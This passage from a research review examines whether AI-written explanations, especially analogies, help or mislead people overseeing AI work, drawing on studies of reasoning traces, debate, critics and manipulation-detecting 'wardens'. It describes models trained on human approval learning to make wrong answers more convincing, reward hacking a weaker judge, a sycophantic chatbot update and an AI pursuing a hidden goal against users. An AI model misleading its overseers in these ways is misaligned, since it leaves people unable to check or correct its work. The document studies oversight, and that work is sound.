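Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They report that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but in their figures it was highest with no explanation (47%), followed by one-sided explanations (44%), traces (42%) and explanations that gave the case for and against (41%).

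All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the 7-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers with the two-sided case could easily be chance (p ≈ .3). The rise in how often they accepted right answers with traces is less likely to be chance (p ≈ .03), but no group's d′ is reliably higher than another's.

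The results also varied with how well people knew the problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, 47% of their judgements were correct with no explanation, 51% with the one-sided case, 57% with the two-sided case and 59% with traces. So of the three kinds of explanation, the one-sided case helped least when people most needed help. An analogy that an AI writes to explain its finished work has the same purpose as the one-sided case, since the AI starts by assuming the work is right.

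A model can argue against an answer without finding an error in it. When R1 gave a correct answer to a calculus problem, V3 objected that someone might mishandle a substitution or forget a factor of one half, but it did not show that R1 had done either. Readers can still use such objections to decide what to check, but those who can't follow the calculation have to judge which side sounds better, much as they would in a debate between two models.

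### Feeling helped

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces. V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without any information about how R1 reached its answers, so participants felt they understood a process the text did not describe. Palod and colleagues suspect such text satisfies readers because developers train models on human approval.

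The published percentages make it possible to work out how well people judged the answers whose explanations they had found helpful:

| Explanation that people found helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 89% | 84% |
| Summary of the trace | 83% | 71% |
| Case for the answer | 79% | 60% |
| Case for and against | 73% | 45% |

When people felt that a trace had helped them, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they felt it had not helped, they accepted 53% of right answers but only 22% of wrong ones, so most of the traces' benefit came from cases where readers found them unhelpful. The two-sided case's benefit came mostly from readers who found it helpful, because those who found it unhelpful accepted right and wrong answers about equally often.

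People rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept it. Either way, as with confidence in the Chinese classroom test, finding a trace helpful did not indicate a correct judgement.

A chatbot may also make people overestimate their understanding, even if they could have read the same text elsewhere. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before making their predictions, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing.

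The students who used the chatbot lowered their ratings the most after trying to explain. They also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who received the texts directly. The texts were the same, so something about asking a chatbot must have made the difference, perhaps that people read its replies less carefully. Each group had only about 34 students, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a clear and correct analogy could teach an overseer less in a chat window than in a document.

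### Trust that follows perceived understanding

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports as its main finding that people's trust in an AI's prediction rose along with their sense of understanding it. The researchers showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to see what a prediction depended on. One chart coloured the part of a circuit board that had led an AI to reject it. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without an explanation and once with one by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

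The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. Truss and colleagues found that 0.239 points of the rise in trust went with the rise in perceived understanding. The remaining 0.016 points were indistinguishable from zero. An earlier run with 63 people and explanations from GPT-4o gave similar results.

This fits the idea that people trust an AI more when they feel they understand it, but doesn't prove it. Each person gave both ratings while looking at the same page, so a better overall impression could have raised both. The explanations also gave people other reasons to trust the AI. The researchers had prompted the model to mention any improvements in accuracy, and the circuit board explanation included the claim that charts like this one had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93%.

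Nobody tested whether participants understood the models or could tell right predictions from wrong ones. The extra trust may have been deserved, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, even though those pages had six more short paragraphs to read, and that difference could be chance. They may have skimmed the explanation, or studied the chart less because they had the explanation. People who seldom used such charts gained the most in perceived understanding and trust, and they were probably the least able to notice a mistake in the explanation.

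Each explanation had six parts, one of which was an example or analogy. For the circuit board, this part compared the coloured area to a pointer showing the inspector where to look closely. Since every explanation included an example or analogy, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from analogies.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Some explanations do help people catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort, and that they decide, not always consciously, whether the effort is worthwhile. Many people won't check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task, so an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than the task itself.

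In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which are slow to solve but quick to check against a highlighted path, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more mazes right when they saw the path.

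The researchers then gave other participants the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"). These participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those who received no explanation. The written path contained all the information in the highlighted one, but checking it meant tracing it through the maze step by step. So an explanation can contain everything needed to find an error without helping people find it.

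In a smaller experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because everyone can recognise a wall. Participants also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, so they had some idea of how often it failed. Overseers often don't get that kind of feedback.

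Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a more general claim, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 comparisons from earlier research and ask whether people with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Better than either alone |
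|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without an explanation. The pattern rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

Their examples show that the same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still doesn't know how the review ends. A small change to the question can also make an explanation inadequate. A highlighted path proves that an exit is reachable, but to check that it is the nearest exit,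 a person would need the shortest path to every exit.

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Suppose an AI names the exit a maze leads to and explains its answer with a path that crosses a wall. The path is wrong, but another path may lead to the same exit.

The experiment behind the circuit-board figures, by Senoner and colleagues, is more evidence that explanations can help. Inspectors who saw the coloured charts caught more defects and also had a higher balanced accuracy (96.3% instead of 88.6%), which is the average of the shares of faulty and good boards they judged correctly. They must therefore also have wrongly rejected fewer good boards, about 0.4% instead of 5%. The chart shows the inspector which spot on the board to examine, so it makes checking easier in much the same way as a highlighted path. Truss and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model's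 step-by-step explanations improved radiology diagnoses more than its ordinary answers did.

### The cost of checking and the felt need to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account can be written as a simple rule. A person checks an answer when

p × v > c

where p is how likely they think it is that the answer contains an error, v is what it would be worth to catch the error, and c is what checking costs. (Vasconcelos and colleagues state the idea in words and include other benefits and costs, but this is enough to separate two effects of an explanation.)

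Suppose the clinic's manager thinks the AI's change has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and that a fault would create double bookings that take her staff five hours to sort out. Checking is then worth up to half an hour of her time. If she can only check by spending an hour with a programmer, she will approve the change without checking.

An explanation could lower c. For example, she might learn from it that the stored copy must change whenever a patient books a slot, and that she can test this in ten minutes by booking a slot and reloading the page on another computer. That is less than half an hour, so she runs the test.

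An explanation could also lower p. After reading the analogy to milk in the fridge, she might feel that the change makes sense and put the chance of a fault at 2%. Checking would then be worth only six minutes to her, so she would skip even the ten-minute test. If the actual chance of a fault is still 10%, the analogy has led her to skip a test she should have run.

Anyone judging an analogy should therefore ask whether it makes an answer easier to check or only makes checking feel less necessary. It can do both. The comparison with milk might remind the manager that stored things go out of date, and so suggest a test, but also reassure her enough that she doesn't run it. This may be why analogies improved students' scores in some of the reading experiments but made some readers worse at recognising which topics they had misunderstood.

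A general warning meant to make overseers more careful raises p equally for every answer, so, like the accuracy figure in the loan study, it can't show them which answers to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 500 people who were considering whether to use language models for health information. Some saw a standard disclaimer, and others read a series of cards that described particular risks. The cards lowered trust by about half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Participants did not judge any answers as right or wrong, so the study did not test whether the cards would help them do so.

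The rule describes people imperfectly because it assumes they know roughly how hard a check will be and how likely it is to find something. Someone who has never thought of out-of-date copies won't consider whether checking for them is worth the effort. An explanation can help such a person by bringing the possibility to mind. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments didn't have to do this, since everyone already knew what to look for.

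This evidence applies to analogies only indirectly, because none of the studies varied whether an explanation contained one. Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and arguments, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared ways of showing a path, and the chatbot experiment compared ways of delivering the same text. A direct test would give overseers work that is sometimes wrong, with explanations that are identical except that some include an analogy. It would also vary whether overseers had a quick way to check the answer, and record who used it. If people who read the analogy accepted more answers and checked less often, the analogy would have made them feel less need to check, even if they said it had helped them understand.

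## People judging models that know more than they do

When readers approve an explanation because it felt helpful, they may also influence the explanations an AI gives other people. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Usually a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and replaces the raters for most of the training. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training still reinforces whatever raises their approval, even if it doesn't inform them.

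### How approval can reward an analogy

In an invented example, an AI gives a wrong answer to a hard question and can explain it either plainly or with a vivid analogy. Raters approve 40% of wrong answers with plain explanations and 60% of those with analogies. For right answers, they approve 70% and 85%. If an approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0, the average rewards are:

| | Plain explanation | Vivid analogy |
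|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The analogy adds 0.20 to the reward for the wrong answer, which is just as wrong as before. How far this changes the model depends on a penalty that developers normally add to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. With the usual penalty, training that runs to its best possible result multiplies the odds of an analogy by

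e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

where r₁ is the reward with the analogy, r₂ is the reward without it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used analogies for half of its wrong answers before training, and β is 0.1. The odds go from 1 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1 (e²), so after training 88% of the wrong answers come with an analogy.

A model that can find the right answer gains more reward by giving it (0.25 to 0.30) than by adding an analogy (0.15 to 0.20), and it can do both. If it can't find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by making a wrong answer more appealing. So training on approval is most likely to produce persuasive errors on questions that are too hard for both the model and the raters.

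OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The main cause was a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality users could select, but that accidentally favoured these metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same rate in answers without it.

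That reward was for a style, not for raters' approval, so the case supports only part of the argument. It shows that a reward can spread a figure of speech well beyond the setting developers had in mind. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but a growing preference for reassuring analogies would be much harder to spot, because each analogy would look like a reasonable attempt to explain something.

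The best-known case involving approval itself is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the updated model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether training on human feedback makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained two small models, both now old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading tasks could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

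For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a general one trained on the public's ratings of chatbot answers, and a specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
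|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task. In the reading task, about half their answers were right both before and after training. If people had only become more willing to accept every answer, their error rate would therefore have stayed about the same. It rose, so they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

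People tried as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But its arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions and used more believable invented evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. Wen and colleagues didn't study analogies, but the training removed the kind of obvious fault that had made some Chinese students wary of the watermelon analogy.

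Later work casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages at all. They repeated the general-reward training with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern still didn't return. So the short passages explain why the model failed to learn, but may not fully explain how it misled people. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation.

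Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies also cut long texts during training. They added that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters often lack time to check long sources.

The dispute doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is still uncertain how often normal training produces such models, and Fluri and his colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. Their findings still fit the invented example, because a model that can't see the passage can't learn to be right, so training can only reward it for being persuasive.

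### Checking an AI that is usually right

Overseers know that an AI's answers may be wrong, and they can ask questions or look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on whether this is enough. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could answer them unaided.

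In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they chose an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for several minutes, and then chose again. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Everyone received advice on cross-examining the model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

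People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. That was significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by accepting every initial answer from the model. Each person had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and they ended up right on 72 of these 192 questions, or 38%. On the others, they were right about 82% of the time. They could therefore somewhat distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.6.

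Many of the 72 successes owed little to skill. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Contradictions are an unreliable signal, since a stronger model may be wrong without contradicting itself.

Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% with them, 69% without), but it did on the questions where the model was wrong (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it's the most encouraging result in either experiment.

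The other experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers, each paid at least $840, worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included the exact meaning of the word that distinguished the two options. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answer.

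| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% |
| AI answer, then research | 74% |
| AI answer and list, then research | 73% |
| Research alone (10 people) | 73% |

The list did not help people detect wrong answers. Among the 67 freelancers who started first, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% versus 74%, p = .027). The difference disappeared among the 39 who started later, after Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The list may have failed partly because its advice was mediocre. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

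People in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. The clinic's manager could make the same mistake with the milk analogy. If she looked up stored copies online, she would correctly learn that programmers use them everywhere and often explain them with a fridge, but she still wouldn't know whether this particular change refreshes the copy.

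Seeing the AI's answer also made people's results more alike. Scores had a standard deviation of 12 points among the ten people who worked alone, but only 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw the answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people this is only suggestive, but we would expect it if most of the freelancers adopted the same answers from GPT-4. Organisations that add a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed would gain less if both had read the same explanation beforehand.

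Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022. In it, Samuel Bowman's team found that people who talked to a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This suggests that some succeeded by using their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

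### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who may know less than either decides which is right. Each system replies to the other, which helps the judge assess their arguments. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A single model that writes a case for and against an answer doesn't have to respond to anyone's objections.

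An opposing AI could show the clinic's manager where the milk analogy fails. Milk smells when it goes off, but an outdated list gives no such sign, so the AI might ask which line of the change replaces the list after a booking. The manager could put that question to a programmer. But the opposing AI could also offer a vivid analogy of its own, such as comparing a stored copy to a spare key under the doormat. This suggests that strangers could get at private records, although the page contains only open appointments that anyone may see. The manager might then reject a good change, or spend her time on security and never ask about bookings.

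Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating on both sides. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

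| Share of judgements that were correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate and a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, and the difference from consultancy on COVID-19 claims was significant (p < .01). The 16-point gain in the 2026 study is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply 92 judges for the debates and 80 for the consultancies. With samples of that size, the 57.6% after debate is not reliably better than guessing (p ≈ .15) or than the 48.8% after consultancy (p ≈ .25). The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

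People's confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy after debates, unlike in the Chinese classroom test. When people were at least 85 out of 100 confident, 75% of their judgements were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements. A manager could reasonably give more weight to a confident verdict that follows a debate.

But consultancy is a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. A real AI system gives its own best answer and may be right most of the time, so accepting its answers works fairly well. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method beat showing people a modern model's preferred answer. Carro and colleagues' results don't provide such a test, because their consultant argued equally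 often for true and false statements.

Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Critics can mislead too

A critic is one half of a debate. It attacks an answer, and the judge decides whether the attack succeeds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the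 true answers determined the reward.

In early trials, though, the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. It had learned to write increasingly long critiques because the judge favoured them. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. Human judges may not favour long critiques, but training still rewards a critic for winning. A short limit would not keep out a misleading analogy, since the one about the key under the doormat takes a single sentence. The limit might even favour analogies, because a careful account of what a database does needs more words.

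There is little evidence yet on how critiques affect human judges. In a controlled study, *ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified more problematic AI explanations with an interactive critique tool than with a simpler one. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected some poor ratings, but it may also have anchored all four people to the same view, much as GPT-4's answers seem to have done with the freelancers.

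### A model that warns about persuasion

Another remedy adds advice without changing the decision or the conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four practical decisions, such as choosing an investment or granting an AI access to files, while talking to an AI. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. For half of the participants, a second, weaker model (the "warden") read the conversation and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation.

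The warden's warnings reduced how often the AI with the hidden goal got its way from 65.4% to 30.4%. They also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from an honest AI. Bad advice lost far more influence than good advice, so the warnings made people more discriminating and not just more suspicious. The warden did worst in a hiring decision, where it often misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the person.

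The warden looks for manipulation, while an overseer's usual problem is an AI that is honestly mistaken. The AI that failed to refresh the clinic's list has no hidden goal, and its comparison with milk is a normal way to explain a stored copy. A warden might therefore stay silent, and the manager might take its silence to mean that the change is sound. This is a real possibility because participants trusted the warden quite highly (3.9 out of 5). Wachowiak and colleagues did not test a warden that looks for technical errors or for places where an analogy fails.

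### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to vary only whether an AI-written explanation contains an analogy while people look for errors in the AI's work. The skin-lesion study at Delft came closest, but its analogies conveyed only the strength of a piece of evidence, and the AI was wrong on just four images.

Other experiments have varied neighbouring features of explanations:

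| What researchers added | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|
| Examples of similar cases | People were worse at keeping their own right answer against wrong advice |
| A neutral written explanation of a prediction | People followed the AI more often, with no change in accuracy |
| Citations of the data behind a chatbot's claims | People rated false claims as less accurate |

The result for examples, from *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, is the most worrying of the three for analogies because with examples, as with analogies, readers judge one case by its likeness to another. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a drop of anywhere from 1 to 25 points compared with no explanation. The result for written explanations, from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), shows that ordinary prose can raise reliance without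 figurative language.

Citations had the most useful effect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated false claims as less accurate with citations than with either computer code or no explanation (both p < .001). Code also lowered these ratings compared with no explanation, but by less. Unlike an analogy, which refers readers to something they already know, a citation leads them to the data behind a claim.

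The missing experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose analogies raise the share of wrong answers that people accept from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers with analogies and another 390 without. Palod and colleagues had about 100 per group. A strong current model may make too few errors for this, so researchers may have to plant some in its work. But a planted error may clash with the explanation around it, which would make it easier to catch than an error the AI made and explained itself.

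## A software change explained by analogy

Overseers can't wait for that experiment, but they can take precautions now. The following invented example shows what several of these precautions would catch and what drawbacks they would have.

A company keeps its documents in shared folders. Whenever an employee opens a folder, a program checks a central database to see whether that employee has permission, and the delay annoys employees. An AI system proposes storing the result of each check for 15 minutes and reusing it instead of checking again. It compares this to keeping a phone number on a note instead of looking it up each time. The reviewer who must approve the change can program but has never worked on the permission system.

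| Phone number | Permission check |
|---|---|
| Directory | Central database |
| Looking up the number | Asking whether an employee may open a folder |
| Number on the note | Stored answer |
| Dialling the number on the note | Acting on the stored answer |
| A friend changes their number | The company withdraws an employee's permission |
| A stranger picks up | A dismissed employee gets in |

The analogy leads to two correct inferences. Using a stored answer is faster than running a new check, just as reading a note is faster than searching a directory. A stored answer can also be out of date, as a note can.

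The analogy misleads about what happens when stored information is out of date. Someone who calls an old number finds out at once because a stranger picks up. But an old permission still works, so a dismissed employee can open the folder as usual and has no reason to report it. The analogy does fit the opposite error, in which someone who has just received permission is still refused because of a stored answer, and complains. A reviewer who thinks only of that case will conclude that out-of-date answers are a minor nuisance.

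Suppose the company withdraws 200 permissions a day, as people leave or change teams, and each withdrawal leaves one stored approval behind. If withdrawals come at random moments, a stored approval has 7.5 minutes left to run on average:

200 × 7.5 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours of unauthorised access a day

This figure measures the opportunity for misuse rather than actual misuse, since most of the 200 people will never try to open the folder again. But a dismissed employee running a script that copies one file per second could take 450 files in 7.5 minutes. Storing answers for only one minute would cut the daily total to 100 minutes, and deleting each answer as soon as the company withdraws the permission would cut it to almost nothing.

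The change has a second fault. The program saves each answer under the folder's name but leaves out the employee's. When a payroll manager opens the salaries folder at 9:00, anyone in the company can open it until 9:15. If payroll staff trigger ten separate checks a day, the folder is open to everyone for 150 minutes. The analogy leaves this out because it has only one person with one note. The reviewer could spot the problem with old permissions, have the AI fix it, and still approve the change with this more serious fault in it.

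### Stating where the analogy stops

The most obvious precaution is to require the AI to state the mapping and its limits. Science teachers have had a procedure for this since the education researcher Shawn Glynn and his colleagues studied how expert teachers and textbook authors use analogies. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* lists the six steps of their Teaching-With-Analogies model:

1. Introduce the target.
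2. Remind students of the source.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Map the similarities.
5. Point out where the analogy breaks down.
6. Draw conclusions.

The AI's sentence about the phone number covers little more than the first two steps.

Another procedure, the Focus-Action-Reflection guide, came out of ten years of research on teachers by David Treagust and others. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* describes its three phases. Before class, teachers consider what makes the concept hard, what students already know about it, whether they know the source, and where the analogy fails. In class, they discuss similarities and differences with the students. Afterwards, they consider how clear and useful the analogy was and how to improve it. The guide puts most of the work before class because even experienced teachers forgot steps of earlier models while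 teaching.

The evidence for these procedures comes from classrooms and is fairly weak. For the thesis *An investigation of the effectiveness of using analogies in teaching and learning* (2011), which Treagust also supervised, Ballard used the guide to teach five analogies to 154 students at an Australian high school. Their scores rose and their misconceptions decreased, but there was no comparison group, so ordinary lessons might have worked just as well. *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text* (2004) has a better design. Trainee teachers read about three scientific concepts with no analogy, a simple analogy or an elaborate one, and the elaborate analogies improved their knowledge. But these analogies spelled out the similarities and added pictures, so the result doesn't show whether stating an analogy's limits helps.

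People also find an analogy's limits harder to write than its similarities. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 doctoral students in Zurich who had learned to use the guide. The students listed 355 similarities but only 149 differences, about five and two per plan, and reported that the task was difficult. Nearly a third of the plans treated things such as proteins as if they had intentions, but only 13 of the 504 similarities and differences showed any awareness of this.

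If the reviewer asks for "differences", the AI might give only trivial ones, such as that notes are made of paper. The reviewer should ask what happens in each case when the stored information is wrong. A good answer would reveal the problem with old permissions. It would not reveal the second fault unless the AI already knew about it, and an AI that knew would presumably have fixed it.

Readers can also miss plain facts. McDaniel and Donnelly report in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* that analogies in scientific texts helped readers draw correct inferences, but that these readers learned fewer facts. When the researchers also highlighted key words, readers learned roughly as many facts as those who read texts without an analogy. In the AI's explanation, the words to highlight would be "for 15 minutes" and "under the folder's name". A reviewer who programs might well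 spot the problem with the second phrase.

### Comparing two cases

The reviewer could also prepare by comparing two similar failures. A gym's turnstile downloads the list of members every night, so it admits someone whose membership ended that morning. A shop's till updates its list of cancelled gift cards every hour, so it accepts a card that the shop cancelled ten minutes ago. Someone who has to write down what the two have in common will probably conclude that a stored approval keeps working after it is withdrawn, and that the person who benefits won't report it. That principle applies directly to the dismissed employee.

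Evidence for this method comes from negotiation training. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave business students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as students who received the cases separately. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) again found that comparing cases had a marked advantage, and that more people used the strategy when they had more help with comparing. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, by the same three researchers, found that for teams, analysing the cases separately was no better than no training.

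So the benefit comes from comparing the cases. A reviewer who only reads several analogies in a row may gain nothing, or may become surer of an error the analogies share, as the medical students did. Gray and Holyoak's advice on teaching also helps here. According to BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?*, they suggest keeping both things visible at once and using matching colours for corresponding parts.

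The negotiators had to use a good strategy, whereas a reviewer has to recognise a fault, so the results may not fully apply to reviewers. The comparison should also come just before the review, because in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiment its benefit disappeared within half an hour. The comparison prepares the reviewer only for the kind of fault in the cases. The gym and shop cases, for example, would not make anyone think of answers filed without a name, since the turnstile checks each member separately.

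### Predicting a result before approving

A reviewer who predicts how the software will behave, and then tries it, doesn't have to rely on the AI's account. Two questions would be enough for this change:

- A manager opens the salaries folder at 9:00 and loses permission at 9:05. What happens if she tries again at 9:06?
- A payroll manager opens the folder at 9:00. What happens if an intern tries at 9:01?

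Someone still thinking of the phone number might expect an error message in the first case, and nearly everyone would expect a refusal in the second, but the folder opens both times. The second test exposes a fault that the AI didn't know about and that no one could have guessed from the analogy.

In the closest research, people make their own decision before they see an AI's advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues report that earlier designs of this kind significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, though people disliked them. They found no such reduction in their own experiment. People who chose first, and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs, followed wrong advice 59% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw the advice and an ordinary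 explanation from the start. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the first kind of explanation was more persuasive because it addressed each person's own choice.

A reviewer's prediction about software has an advantage here, because the software's behaviour shows whether it was right. The reviewer has just seen the intern's folder open, even if an AI argues that the intern shouldn't be able to open it. This advantage seems real, but the experiment didn't test it. McDaniel and Donnelly provide some indirect support, since they found robust learning gains when readers had to answer questions about what they read.

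The main difficulty is thinking of the right questions. A reviewer who has never seen answers mixed up between users may not think to try a second account. A company could partly solve this by keeping a short list of questions to ask about every change that affects permissions, and adding to it after each incident.

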